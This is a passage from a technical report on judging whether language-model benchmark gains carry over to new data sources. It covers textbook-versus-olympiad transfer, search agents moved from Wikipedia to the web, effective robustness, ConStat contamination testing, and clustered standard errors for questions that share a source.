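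in log-odds: 0.088 / 0.651 = 0.13

The two scales agree because none of the four scores is near 0 or 100.

The olympiad gain, six of the 280 sub-problems, is about as large as the variation between runs. Chen and colleagues evaluated each version three times, and the standard deviation of the olympiad score was 1.89 points for the original model and 1.43 points with GEPA. The true gain could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 5 points, or up to a third of the 15-point textbook gain. The textbook gain is much too large to be run-to-run variation.

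The two tests differ in difficulty as well as source. Chen and colleagues chose olympiad problems because they are harder than textbook ones, so the ratio reflects both differences. The sub-problem scores don't show the added difficulty, because Qwen3-8B started with a higher score on the olympiad test. Olympiad problems have about three parts each, and the model could often solve some parts but never solved a whole problem in one attempt.

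The original Qwen3-8B scored zero on whole olympiad problems because of how the researchers selected them. They gave the model eight attempts at every candidate problem and kept the olympiad problems on which it always failed. They selected the textbook problems similarly, but also kept 15 that it had solved once. Some of these failures were probably bad luck. A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts will fail eight times in a row about two-thirds of the time, and may then succeed in the next eight without having learned anything. GEPA's score of 7.04% on whole olympiad problems therefore probably overstates its effect. A fresh run of the unchanged model would give a fairer baseline.

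The other methods provide a rough control because one of them, R-Zero, uses no textbook material. Instead, the model sets its own problems and learns from solving them. The table shows gains in sub-problem accuracy for Qwen3-8B.

| Method | Learns from | Textbook gain | Olympiad gain | Gain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Exercises with answers | 14.98 | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| ACE | Exercises with answers | 12.54 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
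| GRPO | Exercises with answers | 9.48 | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| TTRL | Exercises without answers | 9.48 | 2.14 | 0.23 |
| Intuitor | Exercises without answers | 8.87 | 1.78 | 0.20 |
| R-Zero | No textbook material | 9.78 | 1.67 | 0.17 |
| Bonito | Textbook passages | −1.23 | −21.43 | Not meaningful |

R-Zero never used the textbooks, yet its gain on the textbook test is about two-thirds of GEPA's. This casts doubt on Chen and colleagues' view that the textbook gains measure how well a method absorbed the material. Much of the gain may come from better general problem solving, or from the way the researchers selected the problems. GEPA still leads R-Zero by 5.2 points on the textbook test, but R-Zero's score there had a standard deviation of 5.3 points across evaluations, so that lead is uncertain. R-Zero also changes the model's weights, which GEPA does not, so a closer control would be to run GEPA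 on exercises from another subject, such as chemistry.

Other models gave different results on the same problems. With Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, all seven methods gained more on the olympiad test than on the textbook one. GRPO, which trains the model with rewards for correct answers, lost 0.30 points on the textbook test and gained 7.86 on the olympiad test, so the ratio would be −26, which has no useful meaning. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, all three methods the researchers tried lowered the textbook score, though they ran each only once. The Llama results don't fit Chen and colleagues' claim that both models confirm the pattern of gains that stay local. The ratio of 0.14 applies only to GEPA on Qwen3-8B.

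Chen and colleagues checked that the textbooks could help with the olympiad problems. A stronger model found relevant textbook passages and, having seen the solution, wrote guidance on which ideas to use and in what order. The researchers kept only problems that Qwen3-8B could solve with this guidance, so its score with the guidance was necessarily 100%. With guidance written by a different model, Qwen3-8B solved 62%. The researchers conclude that the textbooks contain what is needed and that current methods fail to use it. That conclusion is probably too strong, because the guidance also supplied a plan for each problem, and working out the plan is a large part of solving an olympiad problem.

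### Search agents that moved to the open web

The evidence for transfer is better for agents that learn to search Wikipedia and then search the whole web. *SAGE* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to write harder training questions. One model writes a question from a Wikipedia passage, a search agent tries to answer it, and the first model uses the agent's attempts to revise the question. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on 20,000 of these questions, using Jin and colleagues' Search-R1 method and the 2018 Wikipedia corpus. They then replaced the corpus with Google Search, without further training.

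The table compares 7-billion-parameter models trained on three sets of questions. The first score column uses new questions made by SAGE, with Wikipedia as the corpus. GAIA is a set of tasks for general AI assistants.

| Training questions | SAGE questions, Wikipedia | GAIA, Google | BrowseComp, Google | HLE, Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions and HotpotQA | 29.1 | 14.6 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
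| MuSiQue | 29.6 | 15.6 | 2.1 | 8.0 |
| SAGE | 38.1 | 24.0 | 2.6 | 7.0 |

The MuSiQue model is the fairer baseline because it was trained on the same number of questions as the SAGE model, with the same kind of reward. The SAGE model beat it by 8.5 points on SAGE's own questions and 8.4 on GAIA, a gain ratio of 1.0 in points and 1.4 in log-odds. But the GAIA scores come from only about 100 questions, so 8.4 points is eight or nine answers. On BrowseComp the SAGE model led by one question, and on HLE it did slightly worse.

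This comparison holds the starting model and the search tool constant, so neither can explain the lead on GAIA. That supports the claim that SAGE's questions are better training material than MuSiQue's, including for use on the open web. But the comparison can't show whether training on Wikipedia improves web search at all, because all three models learned to search on Wikipedia and there is no version of Qwen that used Google without search training.

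*WebSeer* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes the missing baseline. Its agent, built on Qwen2.5-14B, learned to check its answers and search again when they seemed wrong. During training, the agent could search only Wikipedia. The researchers tested the agent and the original Qwen model with the same tools, on both a Wikipedia collection and the open web. The seven question sets in the table are commonly used to test search agents, and the averages come from the published scores.

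| Test | Original Qwen2.5-14B | WebSeer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven question sets, Wikipedia collection | 62.5 | 70.4 | 7.9 |
| Seven question sets, open web | 66.2 | 71.9 | 5.7 |
| FanoutQA, open web | 45.5 | 55.4 | 9.9 |
| FRAMES, open web | 52.7 | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| SimpleQA, open web | 85.7 | 90.0 | 4.3 |

On the seven sets, the gain on the open web is 0.72 times the gain on Wikipedia in points and 0.76 times in log-odds, so most of what the agent learned was still useful with a different search tool and a much larger collection of documents. The choice of scale also affects comparisons between sets. The gain on SimpleQA is less than half the gain on FanoutQA in points, but the two are almost equal in log-odds (0.41 and 0.40), because the original model already answered most SimpleQA questions correctly.

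He et al. point out that WebSeer does even better on the open web than on the Wikipedia collection. But moving to the open web raised the original model's average by 3.7 points and WebSeer's by 1.5, so the improvement is better evidence of the tool's effect than of the training's.

On SimpleQA, WebSeer scores 53.6 points higher than a Search-R1 model that could search only a local copy of Wikipedia. The original Qwen model with web tools also beats that Search-R1 model, by 49.3 points. Nearly all of WebSeer's lead could therefore come from its tools.

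Both studies changed the search tool more than the source of the questions. The seven sets and SimpleQA depend heavily on Wikipedia, FRAMES is based on it, and Google can return Wikipedia pages. The results are good evidence that search skills carry over to a different corpus, but weaker evidence that they work for questions that can't be answered from Wikipedia.

### Comparing a system with many others

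A single pair of systems can give an unusual ratio by chance. With scores for many systems, researchers can fit a line that predicts the out-of-source score from the in-source one. *Effective robustness* is a system's distance above or below that line:

effective robustness = actual out-of-source score − score predicted from the in-source score

Recht and colleagues' ImageNet line, for example, predicts that a model scoring 80% on the old test will score 68.6% on the new one. A model that scores 80% on the old test and 72% on the new one therefore has an effective robustness of 3.4 points. A model that scores 85% and 74.15% does better on both tests, but its effective robustness is zero because it lies on the line.

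*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study of this kind for question answering. The researchers tested more than 350 models, all now old, with between 11 million and 175 billion parameters. They used SQuAD as the in-source test and compared it with 15 other question sets, including Miller and colleagues' four and several from the MRQA competition. They plotted scores on a log-odds scale, where the relation between SQuAD scores and scores on the other sets was close to a straight line, and fitted the baseline to models that they had fully fine-tuned on SQuAD.

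Most changes to the models moved them along the line without lifting them above it. Different architectures were equally robust after the same kind of fine-tuning, and larger models were not consistently more robust than smaller ones. Two training methods designed to improve robustness had no noticeable effect. A developer who tested one of those methods on a single pair of models might have seen higher scores on both tests and credited the method with better generalization, when any other change that improved the SQuAD score would also have raised the other score.

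Models that learned less from SQuAD were the exception. Those given no SQuAD examples, or only a few in the prompt without fine-tuning, were well above the line. The best fine-tuned model beat the best model with examples in the prompt by more than 10 points on SQuAD, but the two did about equally well on the other sets. Most of that lead was therefore specific to SQuAD. For some GPT models, increasing the fine-tuning examples from 16 to 1,024 raised the SQuAD score but reduced effective robustness.

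A gain that is specific to SQuAD may not be specific to Wikipedia, because the 15 sets differ from SQuAD in question style and difficulty as well as source. The results for individual sets help to separate these effects. Models scored almost as well on the new Wikipedia questions as on SQuAD. On DROP, which is also from Wikipedia, scores rose slowly until models reached about 70 on SQuAD and then much faster, so a ratio of DROP gains to SQuAD gains calculated from weaker models would have been too low for stronger ones. Gains on SQuAD carried over less to SearchQA, which pairs quiz-show questions with Google results, than to most other sets.

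Effective robustness can't reveal an advantage that all the models share. If every model was trained on Wikipedia, the line already includes the effect of that training, so a model exactly on the line may still depend heavily on Wikipedia.

Scores on two tests can also be closely related because models improve generally over time. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analyzed the scores of 96 model configurations on each of 12 benchmarks from a public leaderboard. Across pairs of benchmarks, the model rankings had an average correlation of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement. Release date alone accounted for about half the variation in the models' overall ability as measured by the 12 tests. Newer models tend to be better at most things, so a high correlation doesn't show that a gain from one change, such as adding Wikipedia pages to the training data, will appear on other tests. Comparing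 the same model with and without the change is better evidence.

### ConStat's test for inflated scores

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) turns the comparison with other models into a statistical test. It uses a model's score on a reference test to predict its score on the original benchmark, rather than predicting the out-of-source score. If the model scores much higher than predicted, the excess is the estimated inflation. The method needs only scores, so outsiders can use it on a model with private training data.

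1. Choose a set of reference models and a reference test that measures the same ability as the original benchmark. Dekoninck and colleagues used 20 models and added an imaginary one that guesses at random, to extend the curve to low scores.
2. Run every reference model on both tests and rank the scores on each test separately. Pair the lowest score on one test with the lowest on the other, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on.
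3. Fit a smooth curve *H* through these pairs. For any score on the reference test, *H* gives the score on the original benchmark that has the same rank.
4. Run the model under suspicion on both tests and calculate δ = (score on the original benchmark) − *H*(score on the reference test).
5. Draw new samples of the reference models and the questions at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and recalculate δ each time. This procedure, called a bootstrap, shows how much δ depends on the particular models and questions.

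In the paper's example, a model scores 60% on the reference test. The curve predicts a score of 37% on the original benchmark, which is harder, but the model scores 72%, so δ is 35 points. To get a lower limit for δ, the researchers double the estimate and subtract a high percentile of the bootstrap values. If 95% of those values were below 47, for example, the limit would be 2 × 35 − 47 = 23 points, well above zero. The paper's p-value for this example is 0.01%, so a difference this large would be very unlikely without inflation.

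The reference test determines which kind of inflation the method can detect. Dekoninck and colleagues call all three kinds contamination, even when no test question leaked.

- *Syntax-specific contamination* disappears when someone rewords the original questions. The model has memorized their exact wording.
- *Sample-specific contamination* survives rewording but disappears on new questions of the same kind. The model may have learned the answers to particular questions.
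- *Benchmark-specific contamination* survives on new questions of the same kind but disappears on another benchmark for the same task. The researchers compared GSM8K with MathQA, another set of math problems.

Benchmark-specific contamination is the kind most relevant when questions share a source. If the original test uses Wikipedia and the reference test uses newspapers, source overlap that benefits one model more than the others will raise that model's δ. The researchers consider this the least serious kind and advise interpreting it cautiously, because any two benchmarks differ in several ways. A matched test from another source would remove many of those differences.

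To test ConStat, the researchers deliberately trained models on test questions or rewordings of them. Among the 61 usable models, ConStat detected 89% of those with syntax-specific contamination and 98% of those with sample-specific contamination. This is strong evidence that ConStat detects leaks, but the experiment didn't include models whose only advantage came from the source.

Like effective robustness, ConStat can't reveal an advantage that all the models share, so a δ near zero means only that the model's score is no more inflated than the others'.

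The same curve can divide a reported gain into two parts. Suppose an old system scores 38% on the original benchmark and 60% on the reference test, and a new one scores 47% and 63%. The curve predicts 37% for the old system and, say, 40% for the new one. Then

reported gain = (change in expected score) + (change in δ)

9 = (40 − 37) + (7 − 1)

The improvement on the reference test would predict only 3 of the 9 points. The other 6 are specific to the original benchmark. A bootstrap would show whether a 6-point difference is larger than expected by chance.

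### Equal practice on the task

A gain can also come from familiarity with a test's format. A model that has practiced choosing among options A to D may do better on any test in that format, wherever the questions come from. A matched test uses the same format, so it can't detect this advantage.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, argue that researchers should fine-tune all models on the same practice material before comparing them. They tested 56 base models on MMLU and GSM8K. Among models trained with the same amount of computation, those from after November 2023 led older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. When they fine-tuned every model on the same material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 math problems for GSM8K, the leads shrank to about half a point.

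To test this explanation, the researchers gave practice to some of the older models and compared them with the other older models. The practiced models led by 8.6 points on one test and 22.3 on the other, similar to the newer models' leads. After both groups received further practice, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each test.

Another experiment tested whether newer models' gains came from leaked questions or from practice with the question format. ARC (a school science test) and HellaSwag are usually scored by which answer the model gives the highest probability, without showing it the options. Newer models had no clear lead on either test in this format, but they had a large lead when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, with the options listed. If the newer models had memorized the questions, they should have led in the usual format too, so practice with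 multiple choice is a better explanation.

Benchmarks also agree more on how models rank when every model is first trained on each benchmark's training questions. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuned 61 models in this way for each of 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs ranked in the same order on two benchmarks minus the share ranked in opposite orders. The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so the share of pairs in the same order rose from about 76% to 88%. For the closed-book version of Natural Questions, average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. So some of its low agreement came from differences in how the models had been prepared.

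Fine-tuning every model on the same training questions doesn't remove the effect of the source, and it can add to it. The training questions for Natural Questions also have answers in Wikipedia, and about a third of the test questions have a near-duplicate among the original training questions. Fine-tuning gives every model a chance to learn those answers, which makes the ranking fairer but raises the scores. Training questions in the same format from a third source would be better for measuring a source effect.

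The method may also hide real improvement. Solving 600,000 math problems teaches a model mathematics as well as a format, so newer models may have led on GSM8K because they were better at arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues say that their method measures a model's potential after fine-tuning, and that direct testing is still useful for judging a model as released. A company choosing a model to fine-tune therefore needs their method, while someone using a chatbot as released needs direct testing.

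*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the same model on different reasoning datasets can produce substantially different scores, so the choice of practice material matters too. Suitable material is also expensive in specialist fields such as medicine. The paper proposes preparing models with reinforcement learning at test time, which needs no separate training set. Outsiders often can't fine-tune the leading commercial models, but they can at least give every model the same solved examples in the prompt and check whether the gap between models narrows.

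### Score patterns and what to check next

No single pattern of scores proves where a gain came from, but some explanations fit a pattern much better than others. In the table, "control" means a comparable system without access to the source. Each gain or difference in the table is larger than chance would explain.

| Pattern | Explanation it favors | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Similar gains in log-odds on in-source and out-of-source tests | A general improvement | Repeat on a third source, with the same tools for both systems |
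| Large in-source gain, little gain elsewhere; the control gains little on either test | Dependence on the source | Remove the source from the corpus, or train again without it |
| Large in-source gain, little gain elsewhere; the control shows the same pattern | The second test is harder to improve on, or selection lowered the first baseline | Match the difficulty of the tests and rerun the old system |
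| Gain on the original questions but not on new ones from the same source | A test leak, or tuning to those questions | Search the training data and test whether the model recites the questions |
| Gain on new questions from the same source but not on a matched test from another source | Source overlap, or tuning to the source's style | Compare closed-book scores and remove the gold documents |
| Gain with search but not closed-book | Better retrieval, better search skills or search-time contamination | Give both systems the same corpus and check the logs for leaked answers |
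| Gain on several sources in one format, which disappears after equal practice | Familiarity with the format, or a skill that the practice taught every model | Test in another format and try different practice material |
| Small out-of-source gain in points but a large one in log-odds | A ceiling or floor on one of the tests | Use easier or harder questions from the same source |
| Out-of-source gain larger than the in-source gain | A ceiling on the in-source test, or training that suited the second test better | Compare the gains in log-odds and add a control |

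## Calculating uncertainty when questions share a source

Before asking whether a gain is general, a reader needs to know whether it is larger than chance would produce. The usual formula for chance variation assumes that each question was picked independently, but SQuAD was built by picking articles and then collecting many questions about each one. Because a model's mistakes tend to cluster in certain articles, 200 questions about one article are weaker evidence of how well it reads Wikipedia than 200 questions about 200 articles.

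### The clustered standard error

For a test of *n* questions on which a model answers a share *p* correctly, the usual standard error is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The clustered standard error allows for shared documents. Let *s*ᵢ꜀ be the model's score on question *i* about document *c*, and *s̄* its average score on the whole test. The formula that Miller recommends can be written as

SE(clustered) = (1/*n*) × √( Σ꜀ [ Σᵢ (*s*ᵢ꜀ − *s̄*) ]² )

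The clustered standard error is based on the difference between each question's score and the average score. These differences are added up within each document, and each document's total is squared. The standard error is the square root of the sum of these squares, divided by *n*, the number of questions. The differences mostly cancel within documents if each has a similar mix of right and wrong answers, but they add up to a larger standard error if the model does well on some documents and badly on others. With one question per document, the result is practically the same as the usual standard error.

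A common approximation shows how much the variance, which is the square of the standard error, grows because of shared documents:

growth in variance ≈ 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of questions per document, and *ρ* is the correlation between a model's scores on two questions about the same document. A *ρ* of 0 means that scores on these questions are no more alike than scores on any others, and a *ρ* of 1 means that the model gets either all or none of a document's questions right. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of this factor.

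Miller compared the two standard errors using results from Anthropic's models. RACE-H is a reading test like DROP, and MGSM consists of math problems that each appear in ten languages. The last column is the *ρ* that the approximation implies.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Usual SE | Clustered SE | Ratio | Implied *ρ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
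| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0.09 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 0.28 |

Clustering hardly matters for RACE-H, which has only about three questions per passage. The implied *ρ* for DROP is probably too high, because the approximation uses the average number of questions per passage and some passages have many more than others. Miller also concludes that Meta's published error bars for Llama 3 on reading tests are probably too narrow.

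### SQuAD's 48 articles

SQuAD's 10,570 development questions average about 220 per article. Suppose a model answers 90% of them correctly and *ρ* is 0.02. Then

usual SE = √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,570) = 0.292 points out of 100

growth in variance = 1 + (220 − 1) × 0.02 = 5.38

clustered SE = 0.292 × √5.38 = 0.68 points

Accounting for questions that share an article increases the 95% margin of error (1.96 times the standard error) from about 0.6 points to 1.3. The 10,570 questions therefore give an estimate about as precise as 2,000 questions from separate articles would.

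The 0.02 is only an assumption. To estimate *ρ* from real results, calculate the model's score on each article and let *V* be the variance of those 48 scores. With *σ*² = *p*(1 − *p*) as the variance of the scores on single questions,

*ρ* ≈ (*mV*/*σ*² − 1) / (*m* − 1)

A *ρ* of 0.02 means that the article scores have a standard deviation of about 4.7 points. If all articles were equally hard for the model, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2 points. If the standard deviation were 10 points, *ρ* would be about 0.11 and the clustered standard error 1.4 points. When every article has the same number of questions, the clustered standard error is simply the standard deviation of the article scores divided by √48.

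The implied correlations for DROP and MGSM are far above 0.02, but they are between questions about a single passage or translations of one problem. SQuAD's questions about an article are spread over many paragraphs, so they are probably less alike. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, recommends clustering by the unit that the benchmark's makers drew at random, which for SQuAD is the article, not the paragraph.

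### When there are few groups

The clustered formula becomes unreliable when a test has few documents, because it uses only those documents to estimate how much documents vary. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites about 50 groups as a standard minimum, so SQuAD's 48 articles are borderline. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated small tests and found that clustered 95% intervals contained the true score less than 95% of the time. A Bayesian model that gave each group its own difficulty did much better, though in the main experiment it made the same assumptions as the simulation, which gave it an advantage.

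*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested the approximation on real results. One test used GSM-Symbolic, which turns each grade-school math problem into a template and fills it with different details. A small math model answered 100 problems at a time. The standard deviation of its score across draws was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 problems each. In the 10-template case, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time.

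The correlation between problems from the same template was 0.74, so the approximation predicts that the standard deviation should grow by a factor of 2.8. On held-out problems, it grew by a factor of 3.5. The approximation assumes an unlimited supply of templates, but the test with 100 templates drew on much of the limited pool, so its scores varied unusually little. After correcting for this, Qiu predicted a factor of 3.49.

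Qiu also drew sets of 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where the typical correlation between tasks from the same code repository was only 0.037. The correlation ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across the middle 90% of systems, so one system's value is only a rough guide to another's. Qiu then calculated 95% intervals by resampling whole repositories, a method that the software library *evalci* (2026) also offers for grouped questions. With tasks from two repositories, the intervals contained the true score 53% of the time. With one repository they never did, because every resample contained the same tasks. When Qiu instead widened the ordinary intervals using a correlation taken from other systems' results, they contained the true score about 94% of the time.

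Many developers never choose between these methods. According to the blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, only 16% of 445 papers on benchmarks ran any statistical test, and published error bars often have no clear label.

### Why one source can't show how much sources vary

All these methods estimate how much a score would change with different questions of the same kind. For SQuAD, that means questions about other prominent Wikipedia articles. The 0.68 points do not indicate how the model would score on questions about newspaper articles or product reviews.

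NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from "generalized accuracy", which covers only "questions similar to those in the benchmark". Generalized accuracy on SQuAD therefore measures performance on questions about Wikipedia text, though a reader could easily take it as a claim about reading in general.

To include other sources, let *τ* be the standard deviation of a system's true scores across sources, *K* the number of sources tested, *N* the total number of questions and *σ* the standard deviation of scores on single questions. If the sources are random draws with equal numbers of questions, and clustering by document is small enough to ignore, the average score has

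SE² ≈ *τ*²/*K* + *σ*²/*N*

Adding questions shrinks only the second term, so with one source all of *τ*² remains however large *N* is. One source is also not enough to estimate *τ*, because a standard deviation needs at least two values. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) describes the same limit for benchmarks that use language models as judges, where adding questions does not reduce the error from differences between judges.

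### Predicting a fourth source from three

In the SQuAD replication, average F1 scores dropped by 3.8 points on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. The mean drop is 11.7 points, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. Each set covers hundreds of documents, so the choice of questions explains very little of that variation.

If drops across sources follow a bell curve, the 95% prediction interval for a fourth source is

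11.7 ± 4.30 × 7.1 × √(1 + 1/3) = 11.7 ± 35

The multiplier is 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96 because the standard deviation is estimated from only three values. The interval runs from a rise of 23 points to a fall of 47. Most of the systems in the replication couldn't rise by 23 points, because they already scored above 77. The standard deviation is almost as uncertain, and under the same assumption its true value could be anywhere from about 4 to 45 points.

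A simpler argument does not assume that the drops follow a bell curve. If all four sources are random draws from one population, the fourth drop is equally likely to be the smallest, second smallest, second largest or largest, so it has only a 50% chance of falling between 3.8 and 17.4, the smallest and largest of the first three. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result for models that researchers fit in some settings and apply in a new one. When there is nothing to fit, its formula guarantees that the range of drops observed in *n* sources will contain the next source's drop with a probability of at least (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), which reaches 95% at 39 sources.

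But Miller and colleagues chose their three sources instead of drawing them at random, and it is unclear what population they represent. All three are general-interest English prose, so they may be a poor guide to contracts or medical notes. Andrews and colleagues also calculate the effect of testing unrepresentative settings. If some kinds of source could be twice as common in actual use as among those a researcher would pick, and others half as common, the guarantee for three sources falls from 50% to zero.

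### Spending a fixed budget

Adding sources usually improves an estimate of a system's performance across sources far more than adding questions does. The table illustrates this using the formula above with *τ* = 7.1 points and *σ* = 40 points, where *σ* is the value for a system that answers 80% of questions correctly. The results are only illustrative because *τ* is so uncertain.

| Sources | Questions per source | Total questions | SE of the average score |
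|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 3,333 | 10,000 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 200 | 10,000 | 1.1 |

Ten sources with 100 questions each give a more precise average than three sources with 3,333 each, for a tenth of the questions. A new source has its own costs, though, such as licensing and cleaning the text. If preparing a source costs *C* and writing a question costs *c*, the most efficient number of questions per source is

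(*σ*/*τ*) × √(*C*/*c*)

If a source costs as much as 1,000 questions, this gives about 180 questions per source. That is enough for a good average over many sources, but each source's own score would have a standard error of about 3 points. A developer who needs to know a system's score on newspapers has to buy more newspaper questions.

When users will only ask about one source, as a librarian who searches PubMed might, adding questions from that source is more useful than adding questions from others. The questions should still come from many documents. In the SQuAD example, doubling the number of questions about the same 48 articles would lower the standard error only from 0.68 to 0.65, while spreading the original number over 96 articles would lower it to 0.52. SimpleQA Verified spreads its questions as widely as possible by allowing only one per web page.

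When there are only a few sources, it is better to report each source's score separately, along with the number of questions and documents it is based on. In the SQuAD replication, for example, the average drop of 11.7 points doesn't describe any of the three sources well.

Leaving out one source at a time shows how much the average drop depends on each. The average is 15.7 points without the New York Times, 10.6 without Reddit and 8.9 without Amazon. Predicting each source's drop from the average of the other two would give an error of 11.9 points for the New York Times, 3.4 for Reddit and 8.5 for Amazon.

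Developers who train or tune a system on several sources can train it on all but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each source. The more common method splits the questions at random, so every source appears in both training and testing. *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (2024) compared the two methods on heart recordings and notes that random splits can be expected to overestimate performance on new sources. Leaving out a source may slightly underestimate it, because each version of the system trains on one fewer source than the final version. The method works for fine-tuning data and retrieval corpora but is impractical for a large model's original training text, since each round would require training the model again.

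### Comparing two models on the same questions

A comparison of two models is usually more precise if both answer the same questions, because a hard article lowers both scores and partly cancels out. The calculation uses the clustered formula above, with the difference between the two models' scores on each question in place of *s*ᵢ꜀. If the models' standard errors are SE(A) and SE(B), and *r* is the correlation between their sampling errors, then

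SE(difference)² = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × *r* × SE(A) × SE(B)

Anthropic reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' scores on individual questions. If the correlation is in that range and both models have a standard error of 0.68 points, the standard error of their difference is between 0.53 and 0.80 points. Treating the two scores as uncorrelated would give 0.96. Accounting for the correlation only requires keeping each model's score for every question.

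Comparing more models makes it more likely that one will appear better than another by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small language models on 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly when tested one at a time, but only three did after a correction for the number of comparisons. Mandujano Reyes recommends a statistical model that gives each group of questions, and each question within it, its own difficulty. These difficulties are the same for every language model, so anyone studying sources would have to add a term for a language model doing relatively better on a particular source.

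Comparing two models on the same questions cancels out a source's difficulty only if that difficulty affects both models equally. XLNet led BERT-Large by 2.4 points on SQuAD, 1.5 on the new Wikipedia questions and 0.9 on Amazon reviews, but trailed it by about 5 on the New York Times. A paired test on SQuAD could measure the 2.4-point lead very precisely without revealing that XLNet trails on the New York Times. Measuring how much the lead varies between sources requires testing on several of them.

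With enough sources, an analyst can estimate how likely the lead is to hold on the next one. Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, jointly analyze the differences between two systems across many datasets. *Time for a change* (2016) uses a hierarchical model of this kind, fitted to 54 datasets, to calculate the probability that one system will beat another on an unseen dataset. With only three sources, that probability would depend heavily on what the analyst assumed about *τ* beforehand.
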